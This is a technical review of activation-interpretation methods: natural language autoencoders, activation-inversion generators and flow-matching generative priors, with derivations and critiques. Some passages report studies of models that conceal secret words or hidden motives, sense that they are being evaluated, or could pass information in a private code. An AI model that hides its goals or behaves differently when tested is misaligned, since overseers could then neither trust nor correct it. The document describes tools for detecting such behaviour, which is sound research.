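Training doesn't work well from unmodified copies, because the AV has never been given an activation in place of a word embedding and outputs nonsense. For a warm start, the researchers cut off passages at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then train the AV to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the AR to do the reverse. After this stage, the FVE is usually 0.3 to 0.4.

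Claude sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the activation. In the main stage of training, which uses no summaries, each step updates both parts:

1. The AV writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch.
2. The AR reconstructs a vector from each description and takes one step of ordinary regression toward the true activation.
3. The AV learns by reinforcement, with −‖x − AR(s)‖² as its reward, so descriptions with a smaller error become more likely.

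Training the AV requires reinforcement learning because a gradient can't pass through the choice of separate words. For the open models, this training uses GRPO, an algorithm that compares descriptions of the same activation. If four descriptions have errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, GRPO makes the last more likely and the first less likely.

The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training steps, and the NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8. On Gemma-3-27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors. Anthropic has also released NLAs for several open models. The one for Qwen2.5-7B has an FVE of 0.752 on text like its training data, according to its model card, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*. Running NLAs also takes a lot of compute, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

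### The language model as a prior on descriptions

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two parts could develop a code that only the AR can decode. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the warm start, together with a penalty on KL divergence, with keeping the descriptions readable. In reinforcement learning, such a penalty usually measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those it started with. If the penalty has this form and a weight of β, and the AR stays fixed, a standard result gives the ideal AV:

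P(s | x) ∝ P₀(s | x) exp( −‖x − AR(s)‖² / β )

P₀ is the AV after the warm start. The formula resembles Bayes' rule, with P₀ as the prior and the exponential as the evidence from the reconstruction. Suppose description A is ten times as likely as B under P₀, but A's error is 0.30 and B's is 0.25. With β = 0.01, the exponential favors B by a factor of about 148, so B ends up about 15 times as likely as A. With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.6, and A remains about six times as likely as B.

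P₀ isn't strictly a prior, because the warm-started AV already takes x as input. It also reflects the style of Claude's summaries, whose short paragraphs on separate topics persist through training. Because those summaries are specific, P₀ favors descriptions that include details even where the activation doesn't determine them. The AV may then name a particular king when the activation only indicates Korean history.

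To test whether the descriptions contain a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points, or translated them into French, then passed the results to the AR. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The AV could also copy the input instead of describing the activation. It sometimes quotes whole sentences, but many of the training passages are too long to fit in a description.

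### Why an NLA's FVE isn't comparable with an SAE's FVU

An NLA's FVE isn't directly comparable to the FVU of 0.19 to 0.25 that Delisle and Tan measured for Gemma Scope, because the NLA's activations all have length 1. An error in length alone doesn't count against an NLA, and long activations carry no more weight than short ones. So although an FVE of 0.7 seems to mean a somewhat worse FVU of 0.3, it doesn't show that the NLA reconstructs activations less accurately than Gemma Scope.

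The difference can be large. Suppose a method reconstructs the activation (10, 0) perfectly but returns (1, 0) for the activation (0, 1). The total squared error is 2 and the total variance around the mean is 50.5, so the FVU is about 4%. If we scale all the vectors to length 1, the error is still 2 but the variance is only 1, so the FVU is 200%.

Even with vectors of length 1, the score depends on how much the activations have in common. If the reconstructions also have length 1 and c is their average cosine similarity with the activations,

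FVE = 1 − 2(1 − c) / (1 − ‖x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. With c = 0.9, the FVE is 0.8 if x̄ is zero and 0.6 if ‖x̄‖² is 0.5. The model card *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, for an independently trained NLA, warns that another common choice of baseline would raise its FVE by about 10 percentage points.

A fair comparison would use the same activations and the same formula for SAE(x) and AR(s), with both scaled to length 1. Even then, a description of several hundred words would be hard to compare with a code of 64 latents.

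### Edit a description and steer the model

The AR can also turn an edited description into a change in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyme. The prompt asks for a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the line break already mentions rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout this description. They then computed

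Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

and added a multiple of Δ to the activation at the line break. At sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in a cat's house.

Using the difference preserves what the description misses. If Δ is added at full size, the new activation is

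x + Δ = AR(edited description) + [x − AR(original description)]

The term in brackets is the NLA's own error, which stays unchanged. It may no longer fit the edit, just as an old SAE error may not fit an edited code. When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the AR's output for the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

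Since the edited description contains the word "mouse", the steering might just make that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers prompted Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, without mentioning odd numbers, and steered with the resulting difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. However, the model's choice of even numbers depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

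Both experiments show that the AR can turn text into directions that affect the model as the text suggests. They provide less evidence that the AV's original description was true, because the AR might produce a similar Δ from "rabbit" and "mouse" descriptions that a researcher wrote by hand.

### Confabulation

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into separate claims and check them against the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. False claims were usually related to the topic. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention.

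The researchers then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more on average than removing false ones, but among the false claims, removing those related to the text worsened it more than removing unrelated ones. This explains how a partly false description can still earn a good reward. The name of the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history, which may be most of the information the AR needs for the reconstruction. The results varied too much for the AR to serve as a reliable check on individual claims.

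Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. But the AV may repeat a mistake across several tokens if its prior makes that mistake likely, so repetition is weak evidence for claims the AV would generate regardless of the activation.

The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the writing got worse. These checks work only for statements about the input text, not for statements about the model's own state, such as whether it suspects that someone is testing it.

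Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested such statements indirectly. They took descriptions at 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description mentioned an evaluation. The share of such transcripts exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test. For coding transcripts from ordinary use, the share was only 4%. It tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic, and it rose when they added a vector for "this is a test" to the activations.

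These results have other possible explanations, which weakens them. Using a realistic prompt changes the text as well as whatever the model believes about it, so the AV might be describing the text rather than the belief. The vector added in steering is present in the activation that the AV reads, so the steering result may show only that the AV can read the vector. The researchers claim only that the measure moves in the same direction as the model's belief, not that the percentages are accurate.

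They also gave NLAs to an automated auditor trying to find the hidden motive of a specially trained Claude Haiku 3.5. With an NLA, the auditor could identify the motive without any access to the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the broader motive.

The NLA started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its own weights contained information about that motive. The AV might have detected a hint in the activation and supplied the rest from its weights, so this result doesn't establish that the NLA found something in the activations that the SAE missed. Controls that give a describer only the input text can help distinguish these two explanations, and they matter whenever the AV's weights contain as much information as those of the model it describes.

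### More reconstruction doesn't always mean better descriptions

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured how useful the descriptions are for particular tasks. They trained NLAs on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and tested whether the descriptions contained information that was hard to get by asking the model directly.

One group of tests covered a text's writer or period: the age of a blog's author, the era of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of 32 ways of asking the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of 4 to 8 activations than from the text itself. The model evidently had this information but didn't use it well when asked. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so these tests wouldn't work on a model of that size.

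Another test examined whether the NLA's descriptions explain why the model made a mistake. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, then a final question with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen answered incorrectly, they removed the misleading mark and checked whether the answer changed. A judge then had to tell from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the error. This is harder than reporting what the prompt contains, because it requires knowing what the model would have done with a different prompt.

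They also tried several changes to the NLA:

- The AV receives activations from layers 8 to 35 instead of layer 24 alone, though the AR still reconstructs only layer 24.
- It also receives a weighted average of the activations at earlier positions.
- For the last 50 training steps, another model rewards true claims about the text and penalizes false ones.

An NLA with all three changes did better on most of the tests, but not on author age or the effect of misleading marks. Rewarding true claims made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but less sensitive to concepts the researchers injected into the activations. Applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

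These improvements have a drawback for studying what one activation contains, because an NLA description generated from 28 layers and the preceding positions may include information that isn't in x. That information can help an auditor, but it makes the description weaker evidence about x or the SAE's error.

Longer training had a more troubling effect. Scores on all the tests improved sharply in the first 100 steps, but those for identifying a book's period and for revealing how the model solved a math problem then declined, even though the reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the AV drops useful information when other details reduce the squared error more. An SAE has a similar weakness, because its training also favors whatever accounts for the most variance. Both the code and the description might therefore miss a small but important part of the activation.

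Covering long texts takes less compute when activations are averaged over several positions, but averaging works only for information that persists. The descriptions revealed invented facts more often as the averaging window grew, until it extended beyond the invented passage. They revealed a secret word less often each time the window widened, because the word appeared mainly at the start of the model's reply.

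### Generate examples that can be checked

An NLA's description needs a judge or a trained reconstructor to assess it. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, return to generating input texts, whose effect anyone can check by running the original model on them. Their generator, called a MAEM, takes any direction v in the residual stream and writes a text s. Its reward is

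score = highest cosine similarity between v and the activation at any token of s

Training starts with pairs of directions and texts, then uses reinforcement learning on this score. Half of the directions in the reinforcement learning stage are activations from ordinary text, and the other half are SAE directions.

In a test on layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B, a MAEM generated texts to match target activations. After subtracting the mean activation, the cosine between the target and the best token averaged 0.80 for a single text and 0.87 for the best of 64. A search through 10 million tokens of real text reached only 0.60, and NLA outputs reached 0.64 to 0.74. MAEM had an advantage over the NLAs because its training directly rewards the cosine and theirs doesn't. MAEM's texts were about as fluent as ordinary ones.

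A cosine of 0.87 leaves about 24% of the squared length unexplained, roughly as much as Gemma Scope's SAEs miss on other models. A text's activation could therefore be this close to x and have a very different SAE error.

When the target was an SAE latent, at least one of eight generated texts activated it 89% of the time. But when another model used these texts to explain what a latent represents, its explanations were worse than those based on real text. A forward pass can confirm that a text activates a direction, but it doesn't show which property of the text is responsible.

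### Could an NLA describe an SAE error?

An NLA learns to describe whole activations, but the SAE error is a difference between two vectors. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether NLAs also give sensible descriptions of sums and differences of activations. They used the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

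Their first experiment was based on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They combined the activations of three words,

x(king) − x(man) + x(woman)

and checked whether the description mentioned "queen". Across about 30,000 analogies, the descriptions named the right word 80 to 87% of the time when the activations came from the words themselves. They almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The success doesn't come only from associations with "woman": in analogies where the third word's own description never mentioned the target, the combined vector still produced it 77 to 82% of the time. At later positions in the prompt, the results were less reliable for the smaller models.

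They also compared models before and after fine-tuning. Some of the fine-tuned models had learned to conceal a secret word. The researchers subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to the AV, whose descriptions revealed the word for most of these models. Further reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results for models that the NLA hadn't trained on. The NLAs were also tested on detecting models that had become broadly misaligned, where they beat a baseline that had no access to the activations but not the best existing methods.

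The four experiments don't use SAE errors, and neither do the evaluations by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues or by Bazzani and Mossing, so we can't tell from these results whether an NLA can describe one. The secret-word results make this worth trying, but SAE errors pose some additional difficulties.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues scale every vector to a fixed length before describing it. Applied to SAE errors, this would remove the difference in size between a negligible error and a large one, and the AV would write a fluent description of either. A researcher would have to report the error's length separately and compare its description with those of random vectors that have the same covariance as real errors.

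The analogy vector adds two activations and subtracts one, so it keeps one copy of whatever all activations share. In an SAE error, x − SAE(x), most of that shared part cancels, which may leave a vector unlike any the AV was trained on. Adding the mean activation to the error might help. The descriptions also rarely mention what was subtracted, so they may reveal features that the SAE missed but not those it wrongly added. Describing SAE(x) − x as well could reveal the wrongly added features.

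Describing x and SAE(x) separately would give the AV more familiar inputs, but the NLA's own error might then hide the difference between them. For example, both descriptions might mention a legal document but omit a detail that the SAE lost. Training the NLA on SAE errors would be more direct. The researcher could then measure how much of the errors' variance the AR recovers from the descriptions, both overall and for the linear and nonlinear parts separately.

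MAEM's training could be adapted as well. To interpret the error e₀ of some activation, the generator would receive e₀ and earn a reward of

cos( e₀, x(s) − SAE(x(s)) )

for each text s. Anyone with the model and the SAE could check the score without relying on a learned reconstructor. Searching a large collection of real text for activations with similar errors would be a natural baseline, and it requires no training at all.

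## Fit a generative model to activations

A search over texts has to run the language model on every candidate. A generative prior avoids this because it learns from recorded activations and needs no text after training. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (February 2026, later at ICML 2026) presents a diffusion model called the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), which is trained with flow matching. Unlike an SAE, the GLP doesn't assume that an activation is a sum of a few directions.

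### Flow matching

The method starts by standardizing the activations, so that each coordinate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For each training example it draws a vector ε of Gaussian noise and a random number t between 0 and 1, then mixes the activation x with the noise:

xₜ = (1 − t)x + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the activation, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t grows, the mixture moves in a straight line from x to ε with the constant velocity

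u = ε − x

A neural network û, the denoiser, receives only the mixture and t. Training teaches it to predict the velocity by minimizing

loss = E‖û(xₜ, t) − (ε − x)‖²

To generate a new activation, one starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity backward in small steps. A step from t to a smaller t′ is

new vector = xₜ + (t′ − t) û(xₜ, t)

Suppose an activation has only one coordinate, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the mixture at t = 0.5 is 0.2. If x was 1, the noise was −0.6 and the velocity is −1.6. If x was −1, the noise was 1.4 and the velocity is 2.4. Small noise values are more common than large ones, so the first case has a probability of about 69%. The squared error is smallest when the network predicts the average velocity, 0.69 × (−1.6) + 0.31 × 2.4 = −0.36. A step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4 then gives

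0.2 + (0.4 − 0.5) × (−0.36) = 0.236

The value has moved a little toward 1, and further small steps bring it the rest of the way. A single large step to t = 0 would instead give 0.38, the posterior mean. This is the average of the activations that fit the evidence, and no real activation in this example has that value.

The small steps produce a realistic value, but it may be the wrong one. Starting from 0.2, they always lead to 1, although the original was −1 in 31% of such cases. Their expected squared error is 1.24, compared with 0.86 for the posterior mean. The posterior mean is therefore better for minimizing error, and the small steps are better for getting a vector that the language model might have produced.

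### Training the Generative Latent Prior

The researchers trained GLPs for two Llama models, Llama1B and Llama8B. They ran each model on one billion tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text, and used the activations from a middle layer (layer 7 of Llama1B and layer 15 of Llama8B). They left out the marker at the start of each document, which probably makes the data much easier to model, since Delisle and Tan found that the first token accounts for most of the dominant direction in Llama-3.1-8B.

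A billion Llama8B activations would fill about 8 terabytes at two bytes per number, so the researchers kept only a small buffer, which the language model refilled while the GLP trained.

The denoiser is a stack of feed-forward blocks similar to Llama's. It has no attention because it processes one activation at a time. The noise level t rescales the gates inside each block. The blocks work with vectors twice as wide as the activation. In early experiments, narrower networks generated poor samples.

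For Llama1B, the researchers trained denoisers with 3, 6, 12 and 24 blocks, which have 0.5, 0.9, 1.7 and 3.3 billion parameters. The largest is about three times the size of Llama1B itself. For Llama8B, they trained a single denoiser with 6 blocks and 3.4 billion parameters. They trained each denoiser for one pass over the data on a single A100 GPU, and the longest run took 5.6 days.

### The scaling law and what the loss means

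On Llama1B, the training loss follows a power law:

loss(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, which the researchers estimate as six times the number of parameters times the number of activations. For the largest denoiser, C is about 2 × 10¹⁹, and the formula gives a loss of 0.76. Each 60-fold increase in compute halves the gap between the loss and 0.52, so 60 times more compute would bring the loss to about 0.64. The 0.52 is an extrapolation, but some positive limit has to exist because many pairs of activation and noise produce the same mixture, and even a perfect denoiser can't tell which pair produced it.

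The paper doesn't compare these losses with those of simpler models, but two reference points follow from the formulas. A denoiser that always predicted a velocity of zero would have a loss of 2, the variance of the noise plus that of the activation. One that knew only the mean and variance of each coordinate would have an average squared error at noise level t of

1 / ((1 − t)² + t²)

Averaged over all values of t, this is π/2, or about 1.57. The largest GLP has about half that loss, so it must have learned a good deal about how the coordinates vary together.

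A stronger baseline would be a Gaussian with the full covariance matrix of the activations. Its best denoiser is a linear map for each t, which anyone with the stored activations could compute without training a network. Without that baseline's result, we don't know how much of the improvement requires a deep network.

The loss predicts how useful a GLP is. Steering quality and probe accuracy both improve as the loss falls, and neither had leveled off at the largest size.

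### Fréchet distance

People can judge a generated image by looking at it, but nobody can do the same with a vector of 4,096 numbers. The researchers therefore compare large sets of real and generated activations by their Fréchet distance (FD). If the sets have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, its usual form is

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Means of 0 and 1 with standard deviations of 2 and 3 give an FD of 2.

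The researchers generated 50,000 activations from pure noise, using 1,000 steps for each. Even two finite samples of real activations differ slightly, so the distance between a training sample and a validation sample sets a lower bound on the distance to expect between generated and real activations.

| Vectors compared with real activations | Llama1B | Llama8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (lower bound) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
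| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |
| GLP, 3 blocks | 0.68 | not trained |
| GLP, 6 blocks | 0.61 | 5.93 |
| GLP, 12 blocks | 0.55 | not trained |
| GLP, 24 blocks | 0.53 | not trained |

Distances for the two language models aren't comparable, because their activations differ in size and dimension. The best GLP's FD is about 2.4 times the lower bound for Llama1B and 2.3 times for Llama8B. The paper calls the samples "near-indistinguishable" from real activations, which seems too strong for a distance more than twice the bound.

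The paper notes that the SAE has an advantage in this comparison because it starts from real activations, while the GLP starts from noise. But FD measures how typical a set of vectors is, not how accurately each one reconstructs its input. A method that ignored its input and returned a random real activation would reach the lower bound on FD, yet its FVU would be 2, twice that of always predicting the mean. FD would also penalize the best possible decoder for an SAE code, because it returns averages, which vary less than the activations.

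FD also compares only means and covariances. Random vectors from a Gaussian fitted to the activations would score close to the lower bound, and so beat every GLP in the table, even if the real activations had a much more complicated distribution.

As a second check, the researchers plotted real and generated activations along their two directions of greatest variance. With few sampling steps, the generated points covered only part of the real distribution, but from about 20 steps the two sets looked alike. The SAE reconstructions also looked like the real activations, despite their larger FD, so this check can detect only crude failures.

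### Added loss, and where the reconstruction starts

The researchers also compared the GLP with an SAE on added loss, the rise in next-token loss when reconstructions replace the real activations. A GLP has no encoder, so they mixed each real activation with noise at t = 0.5 and ran the denoiser back to t = 0 in 20 steps. The SAE came from Llama Scope. Both models had trained on activations from the base version of Llama8B, and the researchers tested them on both the base and instruction-tuned versions. The test text was 2,048 web passages of up to 128 tokens.

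| Language model | Added loss, GLP | Added loss, SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama8B base | 0.0513 | 0.1976 |
| Llama8B instruct | 0.0860 | 0.2224 |

If these losses are in nats, the GLP typically lowers the base model's probability for the correct token to 95% of its original value, and the SAE lowers it to 82%. Both methods transfer reasonably well to the instruct model. The GLP's added loss grows by two thirds and the SAE's by about an eighth, but the absolute increases are similar.

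*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* suggests that the SAE gives up accuracy for sparsity and so produces unrealistic activations, whereas the GLP's output is slightly wrong but realistic. But much of the difference may arise because the SAE's decoder works from the code alone, while the GLP starts from the real activation, half mixed with noise.

In standardized coordinates, the noisy vector is about 45 degrees from the original, slightly beyond the plateau of about 40 degrees that Heimersheim and Mendel found in an early layer of GPT-2. The noisy vector might therefore do limited harm even without a denoiser, though the GPT-2 figure may not carry over to Llama8B. Inserting the noisy vector directly into the language model would settle this without any training, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

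### How much information each method receives

The paper describes the noise as an information bottleneck, similar to the SAE's limit on active latents. We can compare the two by calculating the most information each could let through. This calculation isn't in the paper, and it gives upper bounds, not measurements.

Each coordinate of the GLP's input is half activation and half noise. Both have a variance of 1 before mixing, so the signal and the noise are equally strong. Shannon's formula for a channel with Gaussian noise then limits the information about the activation to

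½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance) = ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits

per coordinate. Llama8B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so the noisy input can carry at most 2,048 bits.

The paper reports that the SAE has 131,072 latents but doesn't give its L0. If 50 latents are active, there are about 2⁶³⁶ ways to choose them, so the choice can carry at most 636 bits. The code also contains the value of each active latent. Storing 50 values at 8 bits each adds 400 bits, for a total of 1,036. With an L0 of 100, the choice of latents alone could carry up to 1,175 bits.

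With these assumptions, the limit for the GLP's input is about twice the limit for the SAE's code, but the actual amounts of information could be much closer. The noisy input reaches 2,048 bits only if its coordinates are independent and Gaussian, and the coordinates of real activations are strongly correlated. If all the activations' variance were spread evenly over 500 directions, the limit would be about 800 bits. The SAE's code also carries less than its limit, because some latents are active far more often than others. With 32 bits for each value, the code's limit would be 2,236 bits, slightly more than the GLP's, though most of the extra digits would barely affect the reconstruction.

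The calculation shows that nobody has matched the two methods on the information they receive, and how one might do so, but it doesn't prove that the GLP received more. By the same formula, the noisy input carries at most 1,036 bits at t = 0.61 and at most 636 bits at t = 0.67. If the GLP still had a lower added loss than the SAE at these noise levels, its learned prior would be a more convincing explanation for the result. Reporting the FVU of both reconstructions would also help.

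The published comparison is also no direct help to someone who has only a code, with no real activation to mix with noise.

### Probe the denoiser's neurons

The denoiser must represent something about an activation to remove noise from it. The researchers tested whether single neurons inside the denoiser, which they call meta-neurons, correspond to concepts that people recognize. They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether an athlete plays baseball or whether one sentence contradicts another.

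For each task, they added a little noise to the activation at the last token (t = 0.1), ran the denoiser once, and recorded the values of its neurons. They shortlisted the 512 neurons that best separated the two classes in the training data, fitted a classifier to each alone, and kept the one that did best on validation data. The score is the AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher value than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. They also fitted classifiers that used all the features at once.

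| Features | Llama1B, best single | Llama1B, all | Llama8B, best single | Llama8B, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Coordinates of the activation | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| The language model's feed-forward neurons | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| GLP meta-neurons | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

A single meta-neuron is the best predictor for both language models. On Llama8B, the GLP had fewer units to choose from (98,304 meta-neurons) than the SAE (131,072 latents), so a larger selection doesn't explain the result. The meta-neuron for baseball has an AUC of 0.99 and responds most strongly to web text about the sport. The one for contradictions has an AUC of only 0.74, but its top examples express disagreement.

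When the classifier uses all the features, the GLP's advantage over the language model's own activations disappears. This is expected, because the denoiser computes its neurons from the activation and can't add information about a concept. The SAE does worse than the activation even with all its latents, which suggests that some of the activation's information about these concepts ends up in the SAE error. But a classifier with 131,072 mostly inactive inputs is also harder to fit, which could explain some of the difference.

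*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) tests whether meta-neurons capture something that SAE latents miss by training GLPs on two sizes of ESM-2, a model that processes chains of amino acids much as a language model processes tokens. On 110 annotated protein features, the best single meta-neuron again beat the best SAE latent, with an average AUC of 0.90 versus 0.85 for the smaller model and 0.93 versus 0.87 for the larger.

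They then tried to reproduce the winning meta-neurons from the SAE's latents. A linear combination of all the latents typically explained about three quarters of a meta-neuron's variance. For the smaller model, the GLP had beaten the SAE on 104 features, and a classifier using 20 latents matched the meta-neuron on 94 of them. For the larger model, the classifier matched it on 101 of 105. The meta-neurons therefore mostly concentrate information that the SAE spreads over several latents. If the same holds for language models, high meta-neuron scores are weak evidence that a GLP represents what an SAE leaves out.

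### Does the method work elsewhere?

The protein study is also the closest thing to an independent replication so far, and none seems to have been published on a language model.

Its results broadly agree with the original's. Training was stable, the loss fell with compute, and deeper denoisers generated better samples. The best had an FD 2.42 times the lower bound, almost the same ratio as on Llama1B. But the loss fell more slowly with compute, with an exponent of 0.056 instead of 0.169. Hinjos and Urcelay treat their curve as descriptive because their training runs covered too narrow a range of compute to estimate where the loss would level off.

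Hinjos and Urcelay also found that denoising can bias activations that nobody has edited. As a control for a steering experiment, they repeatedly masked a tenth of a protein's amino acids and had ESM-2 fill them in again, for 30 rounds. Without a GLP, hydrophilic (water-attracting) proteins became more hydrophobic and hydrophobic proteins became less hydrophobic. When the GLP added noise to the activations and removed it again in each round, both groups became more hydrophobic. They attribute this to the prior, which pulls activations toward the composition that is typical under it. A completed SAE code could acquire a similar bias, so any study that uses a GLP to repair activations needs a control that applies the GLP to unedited activations.

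### Layers, conditions and neighboring tokens

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* names three main limitations. The GLP models each token's activation separately, takes no conditioning information, and covers one layer of the residual stream.

The paper begins to address the last of these with a single GLP for all 16 layers of Llama1B, which takes the layer number as an extra input. On the middle layer, its FD was 0.66, modestly worse than the 0.55 of a specialized GLP.

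*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow-matching model to generate activations conditioned on the layer, the token's position and a plain-language description, such as "Be helpful". The roughly 270,000 training examples come from datasets built to study particular behaviors, so the model is less suited than a GLP as a prior for ordinary text.

To edit an activation, the method runs the flow backward from the activation to an intermediate point under a description of its current behavior, then forward again under a new description. If the two descriptions are the same, the forward run recovers the original activation, apart from numerical error. Adding fresh noise instead of running the flow backward would permanently destroy some of the activation's details.

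Shi and colleagues use the same round trip to classify activations. They try each candidate label as the description and choose the one that reconstructs the activation most accurately. If the integration were perfect, every label would reconstruct it exactly, so this classifier depends on the numerical errors from integrating in a limited number of steps. Those errors may well be smaller for the right label, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

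An autoencoder can also learn which activations are realistic. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) treats every possible output of a trained decoder as realistic and steers along paths within this set. The set has no probabilities attached, so if it contains two completions of the same SAE code, we can't tell from the set alone which is more likely.

The restriction to single tokens may matter most for recovering an SAE error. The activations at neighboring positions often reveal the topic, the language or the speaker, and a prior that ignores them can't use this information. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) does use many positions, but to predict the average activation over a model's whole answer from its activations on the prompt. Because sampling is random, one prompt can lead to many answers, so the aim is to predict the distribution of these averages.

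They trained a flow-matching model with about 350 million parameters on 500,000 prompts to Qwen3.5-9B, with four sampled answers for each. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian whose mean comes from an ordinary neural network. They evaluated both with the energy score, which is lower when a model's samples lie close to the real answers and have about the right spread. On prompts like those in training, the Gaussian did slightly better (0.0669 compared with 0.0675). On two other sets of prompts, the flow-matching model did better by 2 to 3%. Both models overestimated the variance of the answers by 30 to 96%.

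Averaging over many tokens tends to make a distribution more Gaussian, so a flow may have a larger advantage on single-token activations. The GLP's results don't show whether it does, because its main measure of sample quality, the Fréchet distance, can't distinguish a Gaussian from any other distribution with the same mean and covariance.

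## Combine a pretrained SAE with a prior

Someone who has kept an activation's code z but lost the activation x can combine the code with a generative prior p(x), such as the GLP, by Bayes' rule:

p(x | z) ∝ p(z | x) p(x)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of each possible activation given the code. The first factor on the right measures how well an activation fits the code, and the second measures how common such activations are.

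As of October 2026, no published study seems to have measured how well a prior restores fresh activations from their codes alone. The procedures for restoring activations this way are therefore untested proposals, and the figures for them come from small worked examples.

### What the code fixes

An SAE's encoder always gives the same code for the same activation, so p(z | x) is 1 if x has the code z and 0 otherwise. The posterior is the prior with every other activation removed. For a JumpReLU SAE, an activation has the code z if it meets two conditions:

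- For each active latent i, (Wx + b)ᵢ = zᵢ.
- For each inactive latent i, (Wx + b)ᵢ ≤ θᵢ, where θᵢ is the latent's threshold.

For TopK, the smallest active value replaces θᵢ. If 50 latents are active in Llama8B, the first condition gives 50 equations for 4,096 unknown coordinates. The second excludes many more activations, but the prior is still needed to choose among those that remain.

Neither condition involves the decoder, so the SAE's reconstruction may violate them. In the earlier toy case with two latents allowed, (3, 4, 1) has the code (0, 4, 5, 0), which decodes to (3, 8, 0). But (3, 8, 0) encodes to (0, 8, 8.2, 0), so the posterior gives this reconstruction zero probability.

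Editing can produce a code that no activation has. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1 is either zero or greater than 1, so halving it from 1.6 to 0.8 gives an impossible value. A softer version of the first factor avoids this problem:

p(z | x) ∝ exp(−w L(x))

L(x) = Σ_active ((Wx + b)ᵢ − zᵢ)² + Σ_inactive max(0, (Wx + b)ᵢ − θᵢ)²

L is zero when x meets both conditions and grows as x departs from them. The weight w sets how strictly the result must match the code.

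### The posterior mean and a posterior sample

Suppose activations have two Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The SAE keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero.

Given the first coordinate x₁, the second has a mean of 0.8x₁ and a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The posterior mean is therefore (x₁, 0.8x₁). A posterior sample adds random noise with a variance of 0.36 to the second coordinate. The total variance is 2, so the three reconstructions have these errors:

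| Reconstruction | Average squared error | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| SAE output, (x₁, 0) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Posterior mean, (x₁, 0.8x₁) | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Posterior sample | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The sample has exactly twice the expected squared error of the mean, and this holds for any distribution. Let m be the posterior mean and s a random draw from the posterior. Then

E‖x − s‖² = E‖x − m‖² + E‖s − m‖² − 2E[(x − m) · (s − m)]

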